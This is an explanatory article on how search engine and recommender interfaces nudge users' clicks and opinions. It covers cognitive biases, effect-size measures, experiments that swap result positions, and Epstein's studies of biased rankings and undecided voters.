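# How search and recommendation interfaces bias people's judgements, and how the effects have been measured

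## Nudges, cognitive biases and what an experiment must show

An information access system is a search engine, recommender system or AI answer tool that picks a few items from a very large stock to show a user. It also sets their order, their wording and which options are already ticked when the page loads. Since the 2000s, researchers in information retrieval (the field that studies search) have run experiments on whether these choices change what people click, believe, rate and decide. They borrowed the idea of cognitive biases, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to study systematically in the 1970s, and the idea of the "nudge", a word Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular with a book in 2008.

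*Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a paper on assistants for online search, traces bias in web search to how systems rank content, how pages present it and how users process it, and rejects the idea that search engines are neutral. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a paper on chat-based search, lists habits that users bring to it, including relying on the first results, trusting familiar sources too much and reacting to how a page frames its information.

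One example search illustrates most of the definitions in this section. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical government that wants informed opinions on whether zoos should continue to exist. A citizen with no strong view types "should zoos exist?" into a search engine. The engine returns a results page with, say, ten links, some for zoos and some against. The citizen opens two or three and reports an opinion.

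### Why a ranked list always nudges

A search engine that returns ten articles on zoos has to put one of them first, and that article will probably get more readers than the one in tenth place, even if the engine sorts the links alphabetically or shuffles them. The order is therefore a nudge, which is a feature of the way a system presents options that steers choices without removing any of them, whether or not anyone intended the steering.

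Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, compare interface design to a school cafeteria, where the arrangement of the food affects what the children eat. They count the ranking of a recommendation list as a nudge that works through position, and they repeat a point from earlier work that no interface can present options in an entirely neutral way. Thaler and Sunstein used the word more narrowly, for changes that help people make better decisions. Under their definition, an airline website that steers customers into optional extras is not nudging them. The wider sense suits measurement better, because an experiment can show that a default changed a choice without showing whether the change benefited the chooser.

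The condition about removing options can be hard to apply. Jesse and Jannach point out that some recommenders filter items out altogether, so the user is no longer free to choose them. A search engine that puts an article on its fortieth page hasn't removed it, but hardly anyone will reach that page.

Their survey collects 87 nudging mechanisms. Three broad kinds matter most for search and recommendation. A default is an option that is already selected, such as the search engine a browser uses for the zoo query unless its owner changes the setting. Ordering means putting some options before others. Framing means choosing how to word or present the same facts. For example, a headline writer can say that nine in ten animals survive a transfer between zoos, or that one in ten dies. Nudges also differ in how much thought they require. A hidden link influences people because it takes more effort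 to find, while a warning label is meant to make the reader reflect.

### The biases a nudge may trigger

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning, meaning that the errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. In *Cognitive Biases in Search*, Azzopardi (2021) gives the well-known example of a bat and a ball that cost 110 cents together, where the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5, which only 52 per cent of participants gave in one study he cites. The standard in this example is arithmetic, so the other participants were indisputably wrong.

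Defaults may trigger the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected. Someone who has never opened their browser's settings may be using its default search engine because of this effect, or because they like that engine.

The order of results can affect people in more than one way. Position bias is the tendency to look at and click higher-placed results more than their content alone would explain. The definition accounts for content because search engines try to put the best results on top, and good results would attract clicks anyway. An order effect occurs later, when the sequence in which people read the same information changes their judgement. Psychologists call this primacy when the early items weigh most and recency when the late ones do. Azzopardi suggests that primacy may dominate when searchers read only the top of a list, and recency when they work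 through many results.

A person shows an exposure effect when they shift towards a viewpoint because more of what they see expresses it. If the citizen opens three articles in favour of zoos and none against, an exposure effect would make their view of zoos friendlier, whatever the order of reading. Anchoring is a shift in a later judgement towards a value or answer seen earlier. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that shows a very expensive item first, so that the overpriced items after it look cheap. On the zoo page, a one-line answer above the links could act as the anchor.

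A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording or presentation while the facts stay the same, as with the two headlines about animal transfers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that agrees with what one already believes. This bias comes from the searcher and can start before any results appear, as when someone who likes zoos types "benefits of zoos" instead of the neutral question.

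### What the review found, and why the biases blur

Psychologists have named more than 180 cognitive biases and effects, and Azzopardi gathered thirty-five papers that tested some of them in search. He grouped the papers by domain (health, social and political questions, the general web) and by stage of search, from writing the query through examining the list and judging single items to being satisfied or not at the end. He did not search systematically and does not claim the collection is complete. Coverage is very uneven, with nine papers on order effects, two on framing and one on decoys, where an obviously inferior third option makes one of the other two look better. Three years later, Liu and Azzopardi (2024) reprinted the table of papers almost unchanged in a conference tutorial, *Search under Uncertainty*, and added a session on generative AI. They warn that its tailored answers may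 reinforce biases that users already have.

Not all the findings suggest that users are gullible. In one study, people ignored the popularity figures shown beside suggested searches and picked the better suggestions. In another, people who had to choose a single result were more satisfied and more confident when the page showed six results than when it showed twenty-four. Paid assessors, who label results as relevant or not, gave higher marks after first seeing poor results.

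Azzopardi warns that the biases are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. Anchoring and primacy both predict that the first result will have a strong influence, and confirmation bias occurs alongside the avoidance of unwelcome information. Draws and colleagues use the zoo search to illustrate the problem. Suppose the page has eight articles for zoos and two against, and the citizen becomes more favourable to zoos. An exposure effect could explain the change, because most of the articles were favourable. If those articles also ranked higher on the page, an order effect could explain it equally well. Only a different design can separate the two explanations, such as one that always shows five articles on each side and varies only their order.

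Biases can also work against each other. The review describes two experiments that gave searchers information contradicting their beliefs. When the contradiction appeared in the search results, people issued more queries and searched for longer, apparently looking for support for their beliefs, but their beliefs still tended to drift towards the results. When it appeared in a box of suggested questions and answers, they searched less and read fewer documents. Schedl and colleagues describe a feedback loop that a single session cannot capture, in which position bias affects which items people click, the clicks become training data, and the retrained system produces the next list.

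### Errors can be counted only where there is an answer

A known-answer task is a search task with an established correct answer. Health researchers often use questions such as "does cinnamon help diabetes?" and take the answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical trials on a treatment. Here the answer is no, so a participant who says yes after searching has made an error, and the experimenter can count how often each version of a page leads to one. However, a participant who interprets the question slightly differently can give a sensible answer that counts as an error. Azzopardi notes that somebody might call cinnamon helpful because it can replace sugar.

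An experimenter cannot score opinions on whether zoos should exist as right or wrong. They can only ask for an opinion before and after the search and record the shift, which does not by itself show a bias. Someone who reads a careful article on animal welfare and turns against zoos may just have learned something.

To show bias on a debated topic, an experiment must compare conditions in which the evidence is the same and only something irrelevant differs. If two groups read the same ten articles in opposite orders and their average opinions then differ, the order has affected the judgement of at least one group, although nobody can tell which group ended up further from the truth. The same reasoning applies when two groups read different wordings of the same fact.

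Exposure effects fit this scheme badly. A person who sees eight articles for zoos and two against may assume that the page is a fair sample of informed opinion. If so, moving towards the majority view is a reasonable inference from a false premise. Experiments on exposure can show that the selection of material influences people, but not, by themselves, that anyone reasoned poorly.

A broader objection to the vocabulary of bias comes from a tradition in psychology associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, which holds that quick rules of thumb give good decisions most of the time, given how little time and attention people have. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, grant that shortcuts usually make people more efficient, and they design tools to counter one of them, confirmation bias. Schedl and colleagues go further and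 want recommenders to use some biases for the user's benefit. Their evidence is thin. In one small survey, 48 of 88 people who make playlists said they play their own more often than other people's, and 18 said the opposite. Schedl and colleagues interpret this as people overvaluing their own work, but people presumably also fill their playlists with music they like.

The relevance assessors in Azzopardi's review are better evidence that shortcuts can help. Some of them could see what percentage of earlier assessors had judged an item relevant. They tended to follow the majority, and their accuracy rose when the percentages were genuine. When the experimenters made up the percentages, assessors still followed them, though less strongly. Whether following the majority helped or misled them depended on the quality of the cue, and researchers similarly dispute whether it is rational to trust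 a search engine's top results. An experiment with a rigged page can therefore show that people are open to influence, but not how much relying on such cues harms their judgement on ordinary pages.

Using paid participants may also overstate the influence, because they have no stake in whether cinnamon helps diabetes and have a reason to finish quickly. Someone with a new diagnosis would probably search repeatedly and talk to a doctor. Azzopardi raises this doubt himself and considers the size of the effects in natural searching an open question.

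### How the experiments are built

Random assignment means choosing by chance which version each person sees. For example, an experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether each searcher sees a page with pro-zoo articles on top or one with anti-zoo articles on top. If people picked their own page, animal lovers might mostly choose the same one, and the experimenter could not separate the effect of the page from differences between the people. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody measured.

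A control group sees a page without the feature under test, such as one that alternates between results from the two sides. If the group shown pro-zoo results first becomes half a point more favourable to zoos, and the control group does too, the ranking added nothing to the shift.

In before-and-after measurement, researchers ask people the same question twice. Draws and colleagues used a seven-point scale and subtracted the first answer from the second, so a person who moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" has an attitude change of two points. They concede that asking for an opinion may itself prompt people to reconsider it.

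Preregistration guards against the researchers' own expectations. Azzopardi asks, half-jokingly, whether people who study bias are themselves prone to find it everywhere. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the main safeguards as deciding the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan where others can find it before seeing any outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. If a team planned to compare clicks, reading time and opinions but found a difference only in clicks, it must still report all three. Readers can also see departures from the plan. Draws and colleagues, for instance, disclose that they excluded seven participants with unusual reading times under a rule that was not in their plan.

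### How large is an effect?

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. If 40 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another support zoos, the difference is 10 percentage points. Support is also 25 per cent higher in the second group, since 50 is a quarter more than 40. A reader who confuses the two measures will badly misjudge the result.

Many outcomes are averages on a scale, and a one-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's scores vary. Cohen's d therefore divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores within the groups. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an invented example in which ten people rate one film and ten others rate another. The averages are 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10 and the pooled standard deviation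 is about 0.89, so d is 1.13. This means that a randomly chosen viewer of the better-liked film has a 79 per cent chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the other. The estimate is very rough because the groups are so small. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.16 to 2.06.

Cohen's f is a similar measure for three or more groups. It is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Suppose three rankings of the zoo articles produce average shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1 point. The standard deviation of those averages is about 0.41, so if the standard deviation within each group is 2, f is about 0.2. With two groups of equal size, f is half of d.

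Partial eta squared is a share of variation. It takes the variation that goes with the experimental condition and divides it by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for a sum of squared differences from an average. The value for the two films is 0.26. If the same ten people had given both sets of ratings, it would be 0.71 with the same averages, because the calculation could then exclude stable differences between lenient and harsh raters. A large value from a study in which everyone sees every version is therefore not comparable with one from a study of separate groups.

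The customary labels for these measures go back to the statistician Jacob Cohen.

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cohen's f | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Eta squared | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Lakens calls the benchmarks for d arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even if its d were only 0.1.

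The usual test for an effect yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, counts against "no effect". A large one is ambiguous, because the effect may be absent or the study may have been too small to detect it. Researchers can reduce the second risk by working out in advance how many participants they need. Draws and colleagues calculated that they needed 368 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size f of 0.25 in their design.

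A Bayes factor addresses the ambiguity directly. *Replication of null results* describes it as the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, a BF₀₁ of 8 makes the odds eight to one in favour of no effect, a probability of about 89 per cent. A value near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* gives the usual labels, with 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and 10 to 30 as strong, and treats them as approximate. The same data can also give different Bayes factors, depending on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts.

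## Swapping search results to isolate the effect of position

The top link on a results page usually gets far more clicks than the link below it. Click counts by rank cannot show how much of this gap is due to position bias, because the top result is often also the best one.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, checked how closely rank and quality coincide. They shuffled 16 lists of Google results and asked 14 students to rank the items by how likely they would be to select them. The students' average ranking closely matched Google's, with a squared correlation of 0.91. Counting clicks by rank on such pages therefore also means roughly counting them by relevance.

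Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025), a trade-press report on exhibits from the US monopoly case against Google, describes an early signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Google, too, found that the link's position biased this measure, and had to develop an adjustment.

Experimenters isolate the effect of position by randomly assigning people to see the same result at different ranks. If an article on zoos gets fewer clicks in second place than in first, its content can't explain the difference, because the article hasn't changed. Swapping two neighbouring results changes the page little. Reversing all ten gives a bigger contrast in position but makes the page noticeably bad, and people may search differently when they sense that something is wrong.

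### The examination model

A user has to notice a result before clicking it. The examination model therefore splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(user examines that rank) × P(result attracts a click once examined)

In the simplest version, the first part depends only on the rank, and the second only on the result and the query. *User browsing models* (Wang and Pregibon, 2010) calls the second part perceived relevance. *Position bias in features* (2024) describes this version as common in learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to order results.

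Suppose that 90 per cent of users examine the result at rank 1 and 60 per cent examine the one at rank 2. Of the people who examine article A, 50 per cent click on it, compared with 30 per cent for article B. If A is ranked first and B second, A gets clicks in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of searches and B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent. These click rates make A look 2.5 times as attractive as B, but the true ratio is about 1.7.

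When the two results are swapped, A's click rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent and B's is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent. A loses a third of its clicks by moving down one place. The ratio of its two click rates, 30 to 45, is the same as the ratio of the two examination rates, 60 to 90. An experimenter can therefore work out how much less often people examine rank 2 than rank 1 without knowing how attractive A is.

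The assumption that whether users look at a result depends only on its rank is weak, because someone who finds what they want at rank 1 has no reason to look at rank 2. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of the resulting clicks. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile document, best explained clicks at the early ranks. Models in which some users click rank 1 indiscriminately, or in which attention simply declines down the page, explained those clicks poorly.

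The two models make different predictions about a swap. Under the cascade model, every user examines rank 1, so 50 per cent click article A there. At rank 2, the 30 per cent of users whom B has already satisfied don't see A, so its click rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent. If B satisfied nobody, A would lose no clicks by moving down. The simple examination model predicts that A loses a third of its clicks at rank 2, whatever is ranked above it.

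### Early experiments with eye trackers

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) examined whether clicks could serve as cheap training data for search engines. The researchers asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29 of them. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first one much more. Attention fell again around the sixth or seventh result, where they had to scroll.

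In a second phase, 22 more students answered the same questions while a program between the browser and Google altered the results pages. Some students saw the normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. When asked afterwards, none of them had suspected manipulation. Separate judges ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked.

On normal pages where the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only that result 19 times and only the second result once. Where the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the first one five times and only the second one twice. On the swapped pages, the counts were 15 to 1 when the judges preferred the first result and 10 to 7 when they preferred the second. The second result attracted more clicks when the judges preferred it, but the first position kept an advantage.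 A longer article, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), reports a p-value of 0.003 for the effect of position in each of the two conditions.

These counts are small, and the test assumes they are independent even though the same few students produced many of them. The judges also disagreed on about one in six pairs of summaries, so a student who clicked the "worse" result may sometimes have had good reason to.

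Reversing the list had a larger effect. The average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is good in itself but decent evidence that it is better than the results the user passed over. If someone skips the second link and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third. Such inferences matched the judges' preferences 81 per cent of the time in the first phase, not far below the 89.5 per cent agreement among the judges.

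*In Google we trust* (2007), by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, is the best-known paper from this group. It apparently draws on the same sessions, since the laboratory, the three conditions and the number of students match, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It concluded that students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. They did react when the results were reversed, spending 10.9 seconds on the summaries, against 6.5 seconds in the normal condition and 5.8 in the swapped one, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007).

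Keane and colleagues ran a separate experiment in Dublin, in which 30 science undergraduates answered 16 computing questions using an imitation of Google. Google's top result drew 70 per cent of first clicks in the normal order and only 10 per cent when it was placed last. Its tenth result drew 2 per cent in its usual place and 41 per cent at the top. Position had a large effect, but a poor result in first place still drew far fewer first clicks than a good one did there, and some students sought out the good result at the bottom.

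A German replication found that relevance mattered more than it had in the original study. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski tested 25 students in 2016 with ready-made results pages. When the top two results were swapped, Google's original top result drew about 55 per cent of first clicks, compared with roughly 80 per cent in its usual place. When the order was reversed, about half of the first clicks went to the last link, which Google had ranked first. In the statistical models, position was better than relevance at explaining where students looked, but much worse at explaining what they clicked.

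Most of these students came from library and information studies and may have taken courses in web searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves, after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but people may rate a result more highly because they have just clicked it, which would make relevance seem to matter more than it does.

### Rearranging live Google and Bing pages

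In all these experiments, students answered assigned questions in a laboratory. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the method to people's everyday searches. The researchers' interest came from competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros because Google had pushed rival shopping-comparison services down the results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The researchers wanted to measure how many clicks such changes can shift, without access to Google's algorithm.

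They built a Chrome extension. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page before it loaded, chose an arrangement at random, reordered or hid some elements and then showed the page. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too little for a user to notice. The extension stored the arrangement for each query, so reloading the page didn't show a different order. It recorded the position and type of each click, but not the query or the site visited.

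On Google, the extension either left the page alone or made one of six changes. Three swapped a pair of results (first and second, first and third, or second and third). Two hid the shopping boxes, either alone or together with the advertisements at the top. The last hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected little data, the extension only swapped the first two results.

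Eighty-five people took part between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when knowing they were being observed might have changed their behaviour, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

Google's first result had a click rate of 43 per cent in its usual place and 24 per cent when swapped with the second, a drop of 19 percentage points, or about 44 per cent of its clicks (42 in the paper's introduction). It lost 27 points, well over half its clicks, when swapped with the third. The second result lost 39 per cent of its clicks when it moved down to third. The Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to these 85 people.

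In every arrangement, whichever result was in first place got the most clicks on average. In the invented example above, by contrast, article A got more clicks than article B even when A was in second place. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did there.

The loss on Bing looked larger still, but the estimate is based on about 600 searches, and the researchers advise caution. They also found that position mattered more for queries with more candidate results. They suspect that the top results for these queries are closer in quality, so their order matters more, but they did not test this experimentally.

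On pages where they appeared, shopping boxes took 22.4 per cent of clicks and advertisements took close to 30 per cent. The extension could only hide elements, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding one by comparing the ordinary page with a version in which they had hidden it. The table gives the estimates for Google's first ordinary result on searches that normally show a shopping box.

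| Change to the page | Share of clicks the first result loses |
|---|---|
| Add shopping box | 23% |
| Add shopping box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add shopping box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

Such searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, so these figures are less certain than the ones for swaps alone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use them in a rough calculation for a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its referrals from Google, 70 per cent of those while it ranks first or second. If the average loss at those two ranks is about 53 per cent, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

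This is the strongest evidence that position itself affects clicks in ordinary searches, but the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The researchers recruited people they trusted, by personal contact and email, and told them the purpose of the study. The extension sent data only when somebody clicked, so the rates appear to leave out searches that ended without a click. The experiment also ended before AI summaries regularly appeared above Google's links.

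### Why people favour the top

The extension measured how much position matters, but not why. Under the simple examination model, a fall from 43 to 24 per cent would mean that people examine rank 2 only 56 per cent as often as rank 1. But the Cornell students looked at the first two results almost equally often. The comparison is loose because the two groups searched some twenty years apart, but it suggests that how often people look at each result doesn't fully explain the fall.

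Pan and colleagues attribute the preference to trust. In Azzopardi's account of their argument, search engines have become good at putting relevant results first, and users have learned this from experience, so taking the top result saves effort with little loss. On this view the habit is a sensible shortcut, but it stops being sensible when an experimenter reverses the list, because the top results are no longer the most relevant. The economists Glick and Seabright reach a similar conclusion from click rates. They find that rank affects clicks partly because users have limited attention, but mainly because users rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the individual websites' reputations.

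The Cornell group's 2005 paper concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. Two years later, Joachims and colleagues in the group concluded only that position influences clicks, and conjectured that trust was the reason.

Keane and colleagues prefer another explanation, "satisficing", which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of comparing them all. They cite earlier work by O'Brien and Keane in which people favoured the top items even in plain text lists, where there was less reason to trust a search engine. That work also found that a highly relevant result did better when it came before irrelevant results than when it came after fairly relevant ones. A person who stops at the first adequate result would behave this way. The success of the cascade model also supports this explanation.

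This explanation has two difficulties. Azzopardi notes that for a question like "Who invented Java?" any page with the answer will do, so the experiment can't clearly separate people who settle for an adequate result from people who want the best one. The eye-tracking data also fit poorly with a strict version of the theory. When the Cornell students clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second in 57 per cent of cases. These looks may have been too brief to count as a comparison, since the tracker registers gazes as short as a fraction of a second.

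Wu and colleagues, whose work Azzopardi also reviews, analysed a search engine's logs. They started from Zipf's law, under which the second link would get about half as many clicks as the first, the third about a third as many, and so on. This pattern would fit people who weigh benefit against effort as they go down the list. But the tenth link got more clicks than the ninth, and the eleventh, which opened the second page, got more than either. Wu and colleagues attribute these departures from the law to primacy at the top of a page and recency at the bottom.

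This is the least convincing of the three explanations, at least for the top of the page. The logs contain raw clicks, which have all the problems described above. The eleventh link is the first that people see after giving up on page one, so its extra clicks could come from trust or satisficing just as well as from primacy. The extra clicks on the tenth link are harder to explain by trust or satisficing.

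Better experiments could separate the effects of trust, satisficing and recency. If trust matters, the preference for the top should shrink when people are told that the same list is in random order, and fade in people who use a bad search engine for several weeks. If people satisfice, adding a much better result further down should make little difference as long as the first one is adequate, but if the first is replaced with a useless one, the second should regain nearly all the clicks it lost by being second. If recency matters, the last link should get extra clicks even in random order, and those clicks should move to the seventh link if the page ends there. If people had to read all ten summaries before choosing, any remaining preference for the top could not come from stopping early.

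The explanations may all be partly right. Someone may stop at the first adequate result because they have learned that better ones rarely appear below it. Whether that is irrational depends on how good the ranking usually is and how serious the consequences of a poor choice are, and swap experiments don't measure either of these.

### From clicks to beliefs

A swap experiment shows which result people opened, but not whether they left the page after two seconds, disbelieved it, or went back and read the result they would have chosen anyway. The browser extension could not have detected any of this, because the researchers chose not to record queries or the sites people visited.

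*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) used three experiments with 3,196 participants to test whether people treat a high rank as a sign that a source is trustworthy. Participants clicked higher-ranked results more but did not trust them more. People may still trust a search engine to find relevant pages, as Pan and colleagues suppose, without believing whatever the top page contains.

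## Biased rankings and undecided voters

The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on whether search rankings change opinions as well as clicks. Their mock search engine listed pages favourable to one political candidate first. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), they reported that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more.

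In *America's Digital Shield*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee with the 2015 paper attached, Epstein (2023) concluded from this research that Google alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The experiments support the narrower claim that people who know little about a choice tend to move towards the side whose pages rank first.

### Five experiments in two countries

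For each of the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people in the San Diego area and asked them about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott competed to be prime minister. They chose a foreign election so that participants would have no existing loyalties. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on average.

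Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated both, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine that closely resembled Google. It showed 30 real search results, six to a page, which linked to copies of real web pages. After searching, participants answered the same questions again.

Three independent raters had judged how strongly each web page favoured either candidate. A random third of the participants saw the results ordered from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another third saw the reverse order, and the control group saw a ranking that alternated between the two sides. Participants could open all 30 web pages, but they searched for only about ten and a half minutes on average and spent most of that time on the first page of results.

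In the first experiment, a quarter of the people who saw a biased ranking seemed to notice the bias. Epstein and Robertson tried to mask it in the second experiment by swapping the fourth result with the twenty-seventh, so that one of the six links on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third, they swapped the third result with the twenty-eighth, and nobody seemed to notice the bias. To check whether people had noticed, they asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them and searched the answers for signs of suspicion. They didn't ask directly about bias because the question might have suggested it, and they concede that their method probably missed some people who had noticed.

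The main measure was manipulation power, the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the side that the ranking favoured. It was 48 per cent in the first experiment, 63 in the second and 37 in the third. Each group had only 34 people, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 31 to 66 per cent, and in the third experiment the final votes of the three groups did not differ significantly.

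Epstein and Robertson therefore repeated the third experiment with 2,100 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Manipulation power was 37.1 per cent, and reweighting the sample to resemble the US population lowered it to 33.5 per cent at most. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) also found the effect with a British election, measuring a manipulation power of 39.0 per cent before testing ways to reduce it.

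The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 English-speaking voters who described themselves as undecided and had not yet voted. Each saw results that favoured one of the three main candidates, Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. They knew the candidates well, with average familiarity scores between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. Manipulation power fell to 10.6 per cent.

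### What manipulation power measures

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to topics other than elections. They asked each of 1,137 US residents one of three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (breaking up underground rock to extract oil and gas) is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs about their topic could take part. Manipulation power was 25.0 per cent for AI, 30.9 per cent for fracking and 17.8 per cent for sexual orientation.

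The data for all three topics date from March 2016. Epstein and Li see no reason the results would be hard to replicate today, but they want someone to try. However, the figures for AI come from people who had never used a modern chatbot.

In the AI experiment, 246 people saw a biased ranking. Before searching, 124 of them chose the side that their ranking would favour, and afterwards 155 did. The manipulation power is the increase of 31 people divided by the original 124, or 25.0 per cent. As a share of all 246 people, support for the favoured side rose by only 12.6 percentage points, from 50.4 to 63.0 per cent.

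When two sides start with equal support, manipulation power is twice the change in percentage points. With three candidates, it can be about three times the change. The table converts the results of all eight experiments.

| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Chose favoured side before | Chose favoured side after | Manipulation power | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
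| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, mild mask | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, 2014 | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

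In *Watching the watchers*, a critique on the website of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Katharina Zweig argues that manipulation power exaggerates the effect by adding up the gains of all the candidates, when a real manipulator would favour only one. She also shows that the measure can exceed 100 per cent. If three groups of 600 people each start with 200 supporters for each candidate, and the favoured candidate in each group ends up with 420, manipulation power is 110 per cent. She prefers to say that the Indian rankings moved between 2 and 4 per cent of voters, depending on the candidate.

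Summing is less of a problem than Zweig suggests, because the measure also sums the starting numbers, which makes it a kind of average. Her objection to how people interpret the measure is stronger. The 2015 paper itself at one point wrongly describes manipulation power as the proportion of undecided voters "who can be swayed". In the large US experiment, the favoured candidates' net gain was under 19 per cent of the people who saw a biased ranking, not 37 per cent.

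### Allowing for the control group

Manipulation power is calculated without the control group, although reading about a subject can change people's minds whatever order the results are in. Epstein and Li also asked participants to place themselves on an 11-point scale between the two sides. In the AI experiment, the control group saw results that alternated between the two sides, and its average fell from 1.31 to 1.03, where higher numbers are more favourable to AI.

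Among people whose ranking favoured AI, the average score rose by 0.37, from 1.62 to 1.99. Relative to the control group, this was a shift of 0.65 points towards AI. Among people whose ranking opposed AI, the average fell by 1.60, from 1.78 to 0.18, a shift of 1.32 points away from AI relative to the control group. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5 before the search, so the shifts relative to the control group are roughly a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

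The same subtraction gives the following results for the other topics. A minus sign means the control group moved away from the side in question.

| Side favoured by the ranking | Shift towards it | Control group's drift towards it | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful | 0.37 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
| AI is dangerous | 1.60 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Fracking is helpful | 0.70 | −0.73 | 1.43 |
| Fracking is dangerous | 1.76 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
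| People are born gay | 1.02 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| People choose to be gay | 0.86 | −0.15 | 1.01 |

Search results favourable to fracking had a larger effect than results against it once the control group's change in opinion is subtracted, although the unfavourable results appear much more persuasive in the raw figures. The control group's change is uncertain too, since the group had little more than a hundred people per topic, so small differences between the net figures mean little.

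The large US experiment shows the correction more clearly. Support for Gillard rose by 25 percentage points among people whose ranking favoured her, and support for Abbott by only 13 among those whose ranking favoured him. But the control group also moved 6 points towards Gillard. After correcting for that drift, the two rankings had nearly the same effect, 18 points for her and 19 for him. Zweig takes the drift as a hint that the available material made Gillard look like the better candidate.

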